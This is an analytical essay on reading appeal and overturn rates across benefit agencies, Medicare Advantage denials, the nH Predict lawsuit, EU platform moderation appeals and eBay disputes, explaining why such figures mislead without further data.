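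Researchers find it hard to count the people who drop out early. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, pointed out that a survey cannot record an injury that the injured person never perceived. They were commenting on a study by Richard Miller and Austin Sarat, who asked US households about grievances worth at least $1,000. Out of every 1,000 grievances, 718 led to a claim and 50 to a court filing. For discrimination, the figures were 294 and 8. Miller and Sarat had no way to check which grievances were justified, so their figures don't show how many of the people who dropped out had good cases.

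Better evidence on that point comes from applications for US disability benefits. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied what happened when the government closed local Social Security offices, which made applying harder. Applications from the surrounding areas fell by about 10 per cent, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by about 16 per cent. The closures therefore disproportionately discouraged people who would have qualified, and the effect was largest among people with little education. Appealing takes similar effort, so a harder form may deter strong appeals as well as weak ones.

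The cost of an appeal can grow while the person waits. An American patient who contests an insurer's decision to stop paying for a nursing home has to either leave or stay and risk owing for the extra days if she loses. McKnight's Long-Term Care News reports that this risk discourages people from asking for a review.

### Why appealed cases are unusual

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) that losing parties often know whether the decision-maker made a mistake. If reviewers can usually recognise mistakes too, people with good cases have more reason to appeal than people with bad ones. Appeals can then correct errors more cheaply than taking extra care over every first decision would.

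The argument rests on a comparison that each person makes:

appeal if (chance of success × value of winning) > cost of appealing

Suppose the benefit is worth $3,000 over a year, and reviewers reverse 80 per cent of wrong refusals and 5 per cent of correct ones. An appeal is then worth $2,400 on average to a wrongly refused applicant and $150 to a correctly refused one. If appealing costs between $150 and $2,400, only wrongly refused applicants gain on average by doing it.

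In practice, applicants decide whether to appeal based on their own estimate of their chance of winning. A wrongly refused applicant who puts her chance at 5 per cent values the appeal at $150, the same as someone with no case. In the running example, the wrongly refused are ten times as likely to appeal as the correctly refused, so Shavell's mechanism is working fairly well, but 80 per cent of the errors still stand.

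George Priest and Benjamin Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) explains why the cases that reach a court are a poor sample of all disputes. Both sides estimate how a court would rule. If the answer is obvious, they settle and save the cost of a trial. They go to trial mainly when the case is close and each side is optimistic. Under the simplest version of the model, where both sides have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs win about half the trials whatever the legal standard. A change in the law that favours plaintiffs also changes which cases settle, so the win rate returns to about half.

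Benefit agencies seldom bargain with applicants, so the 50 per cent prediction doesn't apply to them. The warning about samples still applies, both to agencies and to appeals from ordinary courts. In *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?* (2009), Theodore Eisenberg and Michael Heise examined 8,038 civil trials in 46 large US counties and the 549 concluded appeals that followed, equal to about 7 per cent of the trials. Higher courts reversed 41.5 per cent of the judgments that defendants appealed and 21.5 per cent of those that plaintiffs appealed. Any of three explanations could fit this difference: trial courts may make more mistakes against defendants, defendants may choose their appeals more carefully, or appeal judges may distrust juries that award money to plaintiffs.

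### How a less accurate system can have fewer appeals

In the running example, 380 of 10,000 people appeal, which is 3.8 per cent. Of those 380 refusals, 200 were wrong, so a perfect reviewer would overturn 53 per cent. In a second case, the agency replaces its form with a harder one and half as many people appeal. The last column shows a different system that keeps the easier form and makes only 200 wrong refusals.

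| | Original system | Same system, harder form | More accurate system, easier form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Appeals by the wrongly refused | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Appeals by the correctly refused | 180 | 90 | 196 |
| Appeal rate | 3.8% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Overturn rate | 53% | 53% | 17% |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 800 | 900 | 160 |

The harder form halves the appeal rate but prevents no errors, and it leaves 100 more wrong refusals uncorrected. An official who preferred the system with fewer appeals would choose it over the more accurate system, which leaves 160 errors uncorrected instead of 900.

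The overturn rate is accurate for this comparison, but it can also mislead. If the original agency wrote a clearer letter that persuaded three-quarters of the correctly refused appellants that they had no case, their appeals would fall from 180 to 45, and the overturn rate would rise from 53 to 82 per cent. The agency would look much worse, although it had made no new mistakes and had saved 135 people a pointless appeal. Timid reviewers have the opposite effect. If they caught only half of the wrong refusals that reached them, the overturn rate would fall from the original 53 per cent to 26, and the system would look more accurate than it is.

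Multiplying the two rates gives a more useful number:

share of all refusals overturned = appeal rate × overturn rate

For the original system this is 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2 per cent. If the reviewer is always right, at least 2 per cent of refusals were wrong. The upper limit, about 98 per cent, is much less helpful, because the reviewer has confirmed only 180 refusals and the appeals data can't rule out that the other 9,820 were all mistakes. The true error rate, 10 per cent, lies between these limits. Surveys have the same problem when people don't answer, but here about 96 per cent of the answers are missing.

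### Medicare Advantage: few appeals, mostly successful

Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance, largely paid for by the US government, for people who are over 65 or disabled. Insurers must approve many services in advance, which is called *prior authorisation*. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those they reconsidered. Insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 denials, and nobody appealed about 3.6 million.

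The average hides large differences between services. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024 about where patients could go after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, and its *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) presents the appeal figures together. The last two rows of the table show 2022 figures from traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself.

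| Type of denial | Appealed | Overturned, of those appealed | Overturned, of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation facilities | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1% |

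The overturn rate is far higher for nursing facility denials than for long-term hospital denials, but the difference in the last column is much smaller because patients appeal long-term hospital denials twice as often. Insurers also denied 65 per cent of requests for long-term hospitals and 12 per cent for nursing facilities. Appeals therefore reversed about eight denials per 100 requests for long-term hospitals and about two per 100 for nursing facilities.

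HHS OIG concluded from the 95 per cent that insurers denied some patients care they needed, and said the result "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed". The figure doesn't show that nearly all nursing facility denials are wrong, because the patients who didn't appeal may have had weaker cases.

Insurers also reverse denials for reasons other than error. The insurers' trade group, AHIP, replied that doctors' offices often supply information on appeal that was missing from the first request, as Connole reports. If so, the denial may have been reasonable given the information the insurer had. KFF suggests that Medicare Advantage insurers may also reverse denials to protect a plan's public star rating, because a denial they uphold goes to an independent reviewer and losing there hurts the rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to deny freely and reverse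 the denials that are appealed. Priest and Klein expected win rates to move away from half when one side has more to lose, and this would be an example.

AHIP's explanation would be easy to check if insurers recorded whether each successful appeal included new documents. It also doesn't easily explain why overturn rates for rehabilitation facilities ranged from 14 to 86 per cent across insurers, since missing paperwork seems unlikely to vary that much. Insurers' willingness to reverse a denial and the quality of their first decisions could both vary that much.

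Newer figures are available but less informative. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the percentages that large insurers had to publish for 2025. On appeal, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 per cent of denials, compared with 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld denials to an independent reviewer, which may be why its insurers overturn denials more often.

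The drop from 80.7 to 67 per cent is probably not a real change of that size. The 2025 figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers. Insurers also didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so KFF had to weight them by number of members. Kaiser Permanente, which overturned only 40 per cent, therefore counts heavily because it has many members, although they appealed just 1.6 per cent of denials in 2024. An insurer can also report that it approved 0 per cent of appeals without saying whether it received any.

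Doctors and hospitals file some of these appeals, so the appeal rate partly reflects how many staff a hospital can spare for paperwork. To learn about patients' trust, an agency would need to know who filed each appeal.

### British benefit appeals and the extra step

Appeals can fall sharply when a government adds a step before them. Since 2013, most benefit claimants in Britain who disagree with a decision have had to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to look at it again, a stage called *mandatory reconsideration*, before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. New social security appeals fell from roughly half a million in 2012–13 to little more than 110,000 in 2014–15, according to Ministry of Justice figures.

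Some of the fall in appeals was good news, because reconsideration gave some claimants what they wanted. Other claimants may have taken a second refusal as final and given up, as with the harder form in the invented example. The department was also making fewer of the disability decisions that had led to many earlier appeals. All three would reduce the number of appeals, so the total can't show how much each contributed.

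In recent years, claimants have won around two-thirds of tribunal hearings about Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for working-age adults. Fewer than one in ten initial decisions after an assessment led to an appeal. These figures have different denominators from the American ones. Initial decisions include awards as well as refusals, so the appeal rate among people who lost is higher. The win rate covers only cases that reached a hearing, and the department often concedes after a claimant appeals but before the hearing.

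The department has attributed many of its defeats to what claimants said in person at the hearing. Like the American insurers' point about paperwork, this would explain a reversal even if the first decision wasn't careless. It is a weaker excuse for an automated system, though, because a system that takes no testimony from applicants will keep missing the information they would have given.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

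Overturn rates are central to the best-known lawsuit over a health insurance algorithm. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. His estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital.

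The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors' judgement and disciplined employees who departed from its predictions. It also alleges that the company knew the program had "a 90% error rate" and relied on only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealing. Social media posts still repeat both numbers, but neither measures what it appears to measure.

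The complaint alleges that over 90 per cent of appealed denials are overturned and treats this overturn rate as proof that the program is inaccurate. In the running example, the same reasoning would put the error rate at 53 per cent when it is actually 10 per cent. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and adds that the figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. The 0.2 per cent appeal rate comes from a study of marketplace plans in 2021, a different kind of insurance. For the nursing facility denials that HHS OIG examined, the appeal rate was 18 per cent, or 90 times as high.

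UnitedHealth's Optum division says the program doesn't decide coverage. A spokesperson described it as a guide to the help a patient may need, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

No court has yet decided who is right in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge, who had to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true, dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The court's *Order* (2026) then required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the program works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but not the source code. The order leaves open whether the program decides coverage. It also cites a Senate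 staff report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That finding is about timing and doesn't separate the program's effect from that of everything else that changed when naviHealth took over. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

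HHS OIG's figures support part of the plaintiffs' case but don't settle it. NaviHealth handled half of all nursing facility requests and denied 14 per cent of them, and insurers overturned 97 per cent of its appealed denials. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7 per cent of appealed nursing facility denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Such high reversal rates suggest that something is wrong with the first decisions or the way the company defends them. But the overall reversal rate was 95 per cent, so if patients appealed naviHealth's denials about as often as others, insurers must have overturned roughly 92 per cent of the other appealed denials. Near-total reversal is therefore common across the market and can't be traced to one program. NaviHealth's denial rates were much higher for long-term hospitals (73 per cent) and rehabilitation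 facilities (68 per cent), where the court accepted evidence that it doesn't use nH Predict.

Appeal and overturn rates can mislead when one patient receives repeated denials. The plaintiffs allege that when a patient wins an appeal, UnitedHealth soon issues another denial, until the patient gives up. The company denies this. If a patient received four denials, won three appeals and was too tired to file a fourth, the records would show an appeal rate of 75 per cent and an overturn rate of 100 per cent. Those rates would suggest a generous and accessible system, even though the patient had lost her care. An agency can guard against this by following each person to the end of her case instead of counting each decision separately.

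### What the two rates can mean together

An agency can't tell from its appeal and overturn rates alone whether the explanation for them is good or bad, because every combination of the two rates has at least one good explanation and one bad one.

| Appeals | Overturned | Good explanation | Bad explanation | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Refusals are mostly right and people can see why | Reviewers approve whatever the system decided, and people have learned not to bother | A second, independent review of failed appeals |
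| Few | Many | Clear letters discourage weak appeals, and reviews catch the rare errors | Only the most determined people appeal, and many errors stand | A check on refusals that nobody appealed, and a survey of who knew they could appeal |
| Many | Few | Appealing is easy, so people try even with weak cases | Letters explain nothing, or reviewers miss real errors | Appellants' reasons, and an independent review of failed appeals |
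| Many | Many | Most errors get corrected | First decisions are careless and the appeal does the real work | The reason for each reversal, and whether the person sent new evidence |

What counts as few or many depends on the kind of case. Within traditional Medicare, medical equipment falls in the second row and ambulance transport in the third. The agency should therefore compare similar cases, such as those involving the same benefit before and after a change to the letter, and publish the number of refusals and appeals behind every percentage.

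The agency can also measure some of the five steps directly. Delivery records show who never opened the letter. In a short survey, the agency can find out whether people thought the refusal was wrong and knew how to challenge it. The online form can record how many people started an appeal and where they stopped. If half of them leave at the payslip page, the agency has found a barrier, though it still won't know how many of those people had good cases.

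The agency could also send a simpler appeal form to a random half of the people it refuses. If appeals double and the overturn rate stays about the same, the old form was deterring people with good cases as well as people with weak ones. If almost all the extra appeals fail, the old form was mainly deterring people who had little to gain. The reviewers must not know which form each person received.

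### What appeals records do well

Appeals have an advantage over surveys because they show that someone objects strongly enough to act. Ticking "I disagree" takes almost no effort, but an appeal takes time and paperwork and sometimes puts money at risk. Filing one still doesn't show that the applicant distrusts the agency.

Appeals also identify specific mistakes, which neither a trust score nor an overall overturn rate can do. A reviewer who reverses a refusal has the person's file and a reason for the reversal. If 30 of the agency's 200 successful appellants were self-employed people whose income the system counted twice, the agency can search its records for everyone else with the same problem, including those who never appealed. Appellants don't need to be representative for this purpose, because a single case can reveal a rule that affects thousands of people.

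Robodebt shows that the content of appeals can reveal a problem that their number does not. Few people appealed their automated debts to the tribunal, but in 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several of those cases that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not challenge the rulings but kept raising debts the same way until 2019.

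## Reading moderation appeals and what users do after losing

Social media companies make far more adverse decisions than any benefit agency, and European law requires the largest of them to publish how many people complain and how many win. The companies also know whether people who lose keep using the service. The complaint figures show that platforms often reverse their decisions, but not how often those decisions are wrong. Continued use is also hard to interpret, since people who lose may stay because they trust the platform or because their friends are there.

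### Two people can lose over one post

Suppose one user posts a joke about a religious minority and another reports it as hate speech. The person who posted it loses if the platform removes the joke, and the person who reported it loses if the joke stays up.

A platform can therefore please one group at the expense of the other without judging posts any more accurately. If users report 1,000 posts and the platform removes 300, there are 300 losing posters and 700 losing reporters. If it removes 500, there are 500 of each. A researcher who surveyed only posters would learn nothing about the losing reporters, who are the larger group when the platform removes 300 posts.

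Posters and reporters also have different things at stake. A poster may lose one comment, or an account that holds years of photos and brings in her income. A reporter may be the target of the post, a bystander, or an organisation that files hundreds of reports a year. The poster who loses an account is most like the refused benefit applicant, because the decision takes away something she needs.

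Users who report content often lose. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, compares eight platforms' figures for late 2025. For every 100 items that users reported as illegal, Facebook took nine moderation actions and X took 64. Facebook may be ignoring good reports or receiving more bad ones, and platforms may count actions differently. Few users seem to succeed when they appeal decisions on their reports. According to Automattic's *Report Appeals*, Tumblr received 161 appeals about past reports in the first half of 2025. It approved none, rejected two and classed the other 159 as invalid.

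### Two ways to appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act lets both kinds of losing user object. Article 20, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 20 DSA*, requires platforms to offer a free online complaint system for at least six months after a decision. The platform reviews its own decision, but may not do so by automated means alone.

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that this is usually free or cheap for the user, and that the platform pays all the fees if the user wins. The rulings are not binding, although platforms must engage with the process in good faith. A user can also go to court.

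Unlike British benefit claimants, platform users can skip the internal review and go straight to an independent body, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*.

Very few users take their disputes to an independent out-of-court body. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 14,989 such disputes in the reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints the platforms decided. Some users will have been satisfied with the internal decision, but others probably never heard of the independent bodies. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, complains that platforms do too little to tell users it exists.

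### What the reversal rates count

In the two years after the Digital Services Act took full effect, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of the contested decisions (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026).

The reversal rate was higher in the second half of 2025, the first period for which platforms had to use a standard template. Maynard counted 45.3 million decided complaints, and platforms fully or partly reversed their original decision in 17.7 million of them, or 39.1 per cent. That total includes online shops, some of which, such as SHEIN (93.5 per cent), reverse nearly all the decisions users complain about. It leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which published no outcomes. Since the two totals cover different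 periods and possibly different services, the rise from 30 to 39 per cent isn't good evidence that moderation got worse.

We can use the Danish figures to check social media alone. They total about 5.3 million complaints a month across the eight platforms, and 40 per cent of those complaints led to a reversal.

| Platform | Complaints per month | Reversed, of complaints received | Median time to decide |
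|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2,513,000 | 46% | 1.9 hours |
| Instagram | 1,413,000 | 40% | 12 minutes |
| Facebook | 1,082,000 | 30% | 1.1 hours |
| X | 105,000 | 6% | 104 hours |
| YouTube | 67,000 | 27% | 4 hours |
| Pinterest | 55,000 | 28% | 7.3 hours |
| LinkedIn | 25,000 | 69% | 7 hours |
| Snapchat | 21,000 | 12% | 11 hours |

About 74,000 of the 105,000 complaints X receives each month never got a decision, which may be partly why it appears to be the platform least willing to admit a mistake. It reversed 21 per cent of those it did decide. Users who hear nothing have still lost, so both the number of undecided complaints and the reversal rate are worth publishing.

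For YouTube, Maynard gives a rate of 9.6 per cent of 7 million complaints over six months, whereas the Danish figures imply 27 per cent of 400,000. The difference is probably because YouTube files separate data for advertisements, and Maynard adds such categories together when a platform gives no overall total. An advertiser contesting a rejected advert is in a very different situation from someone whose video was removed, so the larger total isn't necessarily the better one to use.

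The appeal rate is even harder to measure, because nobody has a reliable count of the decisions. Platforms must send a record of each restriction to a public EU database and also publish totals in their own reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two for late 2025. LinkedIn sent the database about 180,000 records but reported about 4 million actions taken on its own initiative. It received roughly 148,000 complaints in the same six months, so its appeal rate is about 82 per cent using the database count and under 4 per cent using the count in its own report.

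A low number of complaints wouldn't prove that users agree with the decisions, since some may not know that a platform has restricted their post, as Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati points out. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta makes it hard for users to explain their side or send evidence when they appeal, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied breaking the law.

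The Act allows a platform to temporarily stop processing complaints from users who often file plainly unfounded ones. YouTube reported about 1.5 million such suspensions in six months. The suspensions may save reviewers a lot of wasted work, but they also lower the number of complaints without changing any moderation decisions.

### How TikTok can be 97.6 per cent right and lose 46 per cent of appeals

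TikTok reversed almost half of the decisions that users contested in late 2025. For the same period, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reported that 97.6 per cent of TikTok's automated enforcement decisions were later confirmed as accurate. These figures can both be true because the first is a share of contested decisions and the second is a share of automated decisions.

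Trujillo and colleagues list the 97.6 per cent as TikTok's *precision*. Its *accuracy* was 91.8 per cent, and its *recall* was 93.8 per cent. The three measures are:

accuracy = (correct removals + items correctly left up) ÷ all items judged

precision = correct removals ÷ all removals

recall = correct removals ÷ all items that break the rules

Low precision harms posters because the system removes many innocent posts, and low recall harms reporters because it misses many posts that break the rules. Accuracy can hide both problems when most posts are harmless. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9 per cent for user content alongside a recall of 0.15 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that its automated system caught fewer than two in every 1,000 items that broke the rules, but still had high accuracy because it correctly left almost everything else alone.

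A rough calculation from the Danish figures shows that precision can be high even when the reversal rate is also high. TikTok made about 42 million moderation decisions a month on its own initiative. Every 1,000 of these led to about 60 complaints and 28 reversals. If all the decisions that drew no complaint were correct, 97.2 per cent of the total would have been right, even though almost half of the complaints succeeded.

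But the calculation also gives a reason to doubt the 97.6 per cent precision figure. It implies 24 wrong decisions per 1,000, but TikTok reversed 28, even before counting any uncontested mistakes. The two measures may cover different decisions, since the precision figure concerns automated moderation and users can also complain about human decisions or rejected reports. TikTok may also reverse some decisions it doesn't consider errors. If 5 per cent of the 940 uncontested decisions were wrong, there would be 47 more mistakes, and only 92.5 per cent of all decisions would be right.

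In its *DSA Transparency report* (2023), TikTok measured the error rate of its automated moderation by the share of videos and adverts it reinstated after an appeal. This gave an error rate of about 6 per cent and an accuracy of about 94 per cent. If TikTok divided by all removals, it counted every wrong removal that nobody contested as correct, and so treated silence as agreement, as Australian officials did with Robodebt.

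TikTok may have changed its method since. Its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025) gave an accuracy of 99.2 per cent for the first half of 2025, and six months later the reported figure was 91.8 per cent. The new reporting template is a more likely cause than a sudden drop in performance. To find the real error rate, a platform would have to give reviewers a random sample of all its decisions, contested or not, without telling them what the system had decided.

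### Rulings without the evidence

Independent review should be more trustworthy than a platform's review of itself if the reviewer can see the post. Appeals Centre Europe, which is based in Ireland and covers six platforms, often can't see the post. It asks the platform for the content, and if the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user by default.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) gives the results of 10,285 decisions. The centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform in 1,193 cases, reviewed it and disagreed in 1,714, and ruled by default in 7,378. Its overturn rate can be calculated in two ways:

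reviewed cases only = 1,714 ÷ (1,714 + 1,193) = 59%

defaults included = (1,714 + 7,378) ÷ 10,285 = 88%

Default rulings are sensible, because otherwise a platform could win by withholding the file, but they aren't evidence that the original decisions were wrong. If the platforms were right in every default case, the true share of wrong decisions among these disputes would be 17 per cent (1,714 ÷ 10,285), and if they were wrong in all of them, it would be 88 per cent. The range is wide because most of the data is missing, as in a survey that most people don't answer.

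Counting defaults can reverse a comparison. The next table uses the centre's rounded totals. The centre does not publish the number of defaults for suspended accounts, but subtracting the other defaults from the total leaves roughly 5,000.

| What the user disputed | Reviewed | Decided by default | Overturned, reviewed only | Overturned, defaults included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content left up | 2,150 | 1,100 | 63% | 75% |
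| Content removed | 590 | 1,200 | 52% | 84% |
| Account suspended | 130 | 5,000 | 35% | 98% |

The centre was least likely to overturn suspensions among the cases it could review, but suspensions appear to be the platforms' worst decisions when defaults are included.

Users sent the centre more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts. More than 5,000 were within its remit, but it reviewed content in fewer than 150 of those, or under 3 per cent. According to the centre, platforms sometimes replied that they couldn't find the content, and sometimes sent only the text of the user's profile. The 35 per cent overturn rate is based only on cases where platforms supplied the content. If platforms found it easier to supply content for clear violations, the rate for all suspensions would be higher.

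The centre has better evidence on posts that a platform has left up, because it can often open the link itself. It overturned 1,006 of 1,433 decisions (70 per cent) to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech. The rate ranged from 58 per cent for YouTube to 83 per cent for TikTok. It also overturned 35 of 77 decisions to remove posts as hate speech. The centre applies the platforms' own rules, so under those rules both the users who reported posts and the users whose posts were removed were often right.

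The 70 per cent is still not the error rate for hate speech reports in general. Three campaigning organisations supplied more than 1,000 of the disputes that the centre reviewed about content left up. They know the rules well, and such organisations often choose cases to show where moderation fails. The centre overturned 84 per cent of the reviewed decisions that digiQ, a Slovak association, had challenged. Such cases can reveal a weakness, such as automated filters missing slurs in Slovak, but they can't show how common it is across all reports.

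Other bodies have the same problem with missing files. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a body based in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded cases and in 72.1 per cent of those that got a substantive review. When it needed to see content that a platform had restricted, it based 66 per cent of its decisions on missing information, and nearly all of these favoured the user. Eder, Russo and their colleagues all work for either User Rights or a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in wider use of dispute settlement.

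Default rulings probably also explain much of a gap in Maynard's totals. Platforms reversed 39.1 per cent of internal complaints, but independent bodies ruled against them in 6,641 of 7,770 disputes, or 85.5 per cent. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may reach the independent bodies, or that platforms may be too easy on themselves. Both could be true, but 85.5 per cent is close to the Appeals Centre's rate with defaults included, and much higher than its rate for cases it reviewed.

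Users who win an appeal don't necessarily get their post or account back. Eder and colleagues report that people who went to User Rights got what they wanted in 69 per cent of TikTok cases and less than 7 per cent of Meta cases. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the campaigning organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. A survey of losers should therefore include people who won an appeal but got nothing from it. They may trust the platform less than people who never appealed, because they have seen it do nothing after an independent body ruled that it was wrong.

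### eBay buyers who lost and spent more

Platforms can also track what people do after a decision. Colin Rule, who ran eBay and PayPal's online dispute system from 2003 to 2011, had little faith in satisfaction surveys. In *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (2012), he reports that satisfaction mostly followed the outcome. It was also "relatively easy to manipulate satisfaction numbers" by automatically paying out more claims, but the benefits would disappear quickly once the payments stopped.

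Rule's team measured spending instead. They took buyers who were active in a given month, separated those who filed a dispute that month from those who didn't, and calculated an *activity ratio* for each account:

activity ratio = spending in the three months after ÷ spending in the three months before

A buyer who spent $300 before a dispute and $342 after it has a ratio of 114 per cent. The team examined hundreds of thousands of accounts and expected winners to spend more and losers to spend less.

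| Group of buyers | Activity ratio |
|---|---|
| Filed no dispute | about 108% |
| Filed a dispute, all outcomes | about 114% |
| Settled amicably with the seller | about 117% |
| Won outright | about 114% |
| Lost | between the ratios for non-filers and outright winners |
| Dispute lasted more than six weeks | below 108% |

Buyers who lost their disputes increased their spending less than winners but more than people who had filed no dispute. Only buyers whose disputes lasted more than six weeks, under 1 per cent of the accounts, fell below the non-filers. Rule concluded that buyers learn from a dispute that help is available, which makes them more confident about buying again. On this view, an efficient process matters more than a favourable answer. By comparison, Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days, or about nine weeks, to reach a decision.

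Rule calls the comparison a "backward-looking A/B test", but an A/B test assigns people at random, and here buyers decided whether to file. People who are starting to shop more have more purchases that can go wrong, so they could file more disputes and also spend more afterwards, even if the dispute process had no effect. The increase was much larger for buyers filing their first dispute, which fits Rule's explanation but would also appear if many of them were new customers whose spending was already growing.

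Some people who received a broken item must also have given up on eBay without complaining. The study counts them among the non-filers, which lowers the non-filers' ratio and makes filing look better. Buyers who asked their credit card company for a refund instead did not increase their spending. Rule treats this as a sign that eBay's own process made the difference, but people who already distrusted eBay may have been more likely to turn to their card company.

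The delay may not have caused the lower spending either. A dispute that lasts six weeks probably involves a more expensive item or a more stubborn seller. Rule also had a commercial interest in the result, because he was chief executive of Modria, a company that provided online dispute systems, when the article appeared.

A better study would use random assignment. A marketplace could randomly choose which disputes to handle first, then compare losers who got a quick answer with losers who waited. It could also compare all buyers who received a faulty item, whether or not they complained, which would remove much of the difference between filers and non-filers.

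Even a perfect study of spending would not show why people stayed. Rule describes users who said that a bad experience would make them leave, then came back two days later and used the site more than ever. Rule took this as evidence that surveys are unreliable, but someone can report her anger truthfully and still return because eBay has the part she needs.

Continued use is better evidence of trust where leaving is easy. A shopper can buy the same lamp elsewhere within minutes, but a social media user would have to leave her contacts behind, and a refused benefit applicant has nowhere else to apply.

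### What people post after a removal

*Social Media Governance* (2021), by Tom Tyler, Matthew Katsaros and colleagues, examined whether Facebook users broke the rules again after the company removed their posts. Those who thought Facebook had treated them fairly were less likely to do so. The study extends Tyler's earlier research on police and courts to a private company, and it uses recorded behaviour as well as survey answers. But perceived fairness was not randomly assigned, so the link may arise because people who respect rules in general are more likely to see a removal as fair and less likely to offend again.

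Explanations seem to help too. Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019). Users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, so explaining thousands of decisions may be practical. However, moderators chose when to explain, and they may have done so more often for users who seemed willing to learn.

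In another 2019 study, Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of a removal, so they were judging a real decision against them that was still fresh in their memory. Only 18 per cent accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37 per cent didn't understand why it had happened. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to consider posting again.

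Appeals seem to improve perceived fairness less than explanations do. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several appeal designs in a large online experiment, published in 2020 as *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision, but some also objected to automated moderation or to the platform's right to moderate, which an appeal about one post doesn't address.

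The job seekers who preferred hiring systems with a human review had not yet been turned down, so for them an appeal was protection in case they were. Someone who has already lost may see it as more work with little chance of success. Vaccaro and colleagues measured perceptions, so their result doesn't show that appeals are useless. An appeal that restores a wrongly removed post has succeeded, even if the user remains annoyed.

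*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West, 2023) gives stronger evidence on the effect of the removal itself. It applied a regression discontinuity design to 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software scored each comment, and comments just past a threshold were much more likely to be deleted or hidden than comments just short of it. People whose comments Facebook deleted broke the rules less afterwards. They also commented less for a while, but that effect faded sooner. Hiding a comment had little effect.

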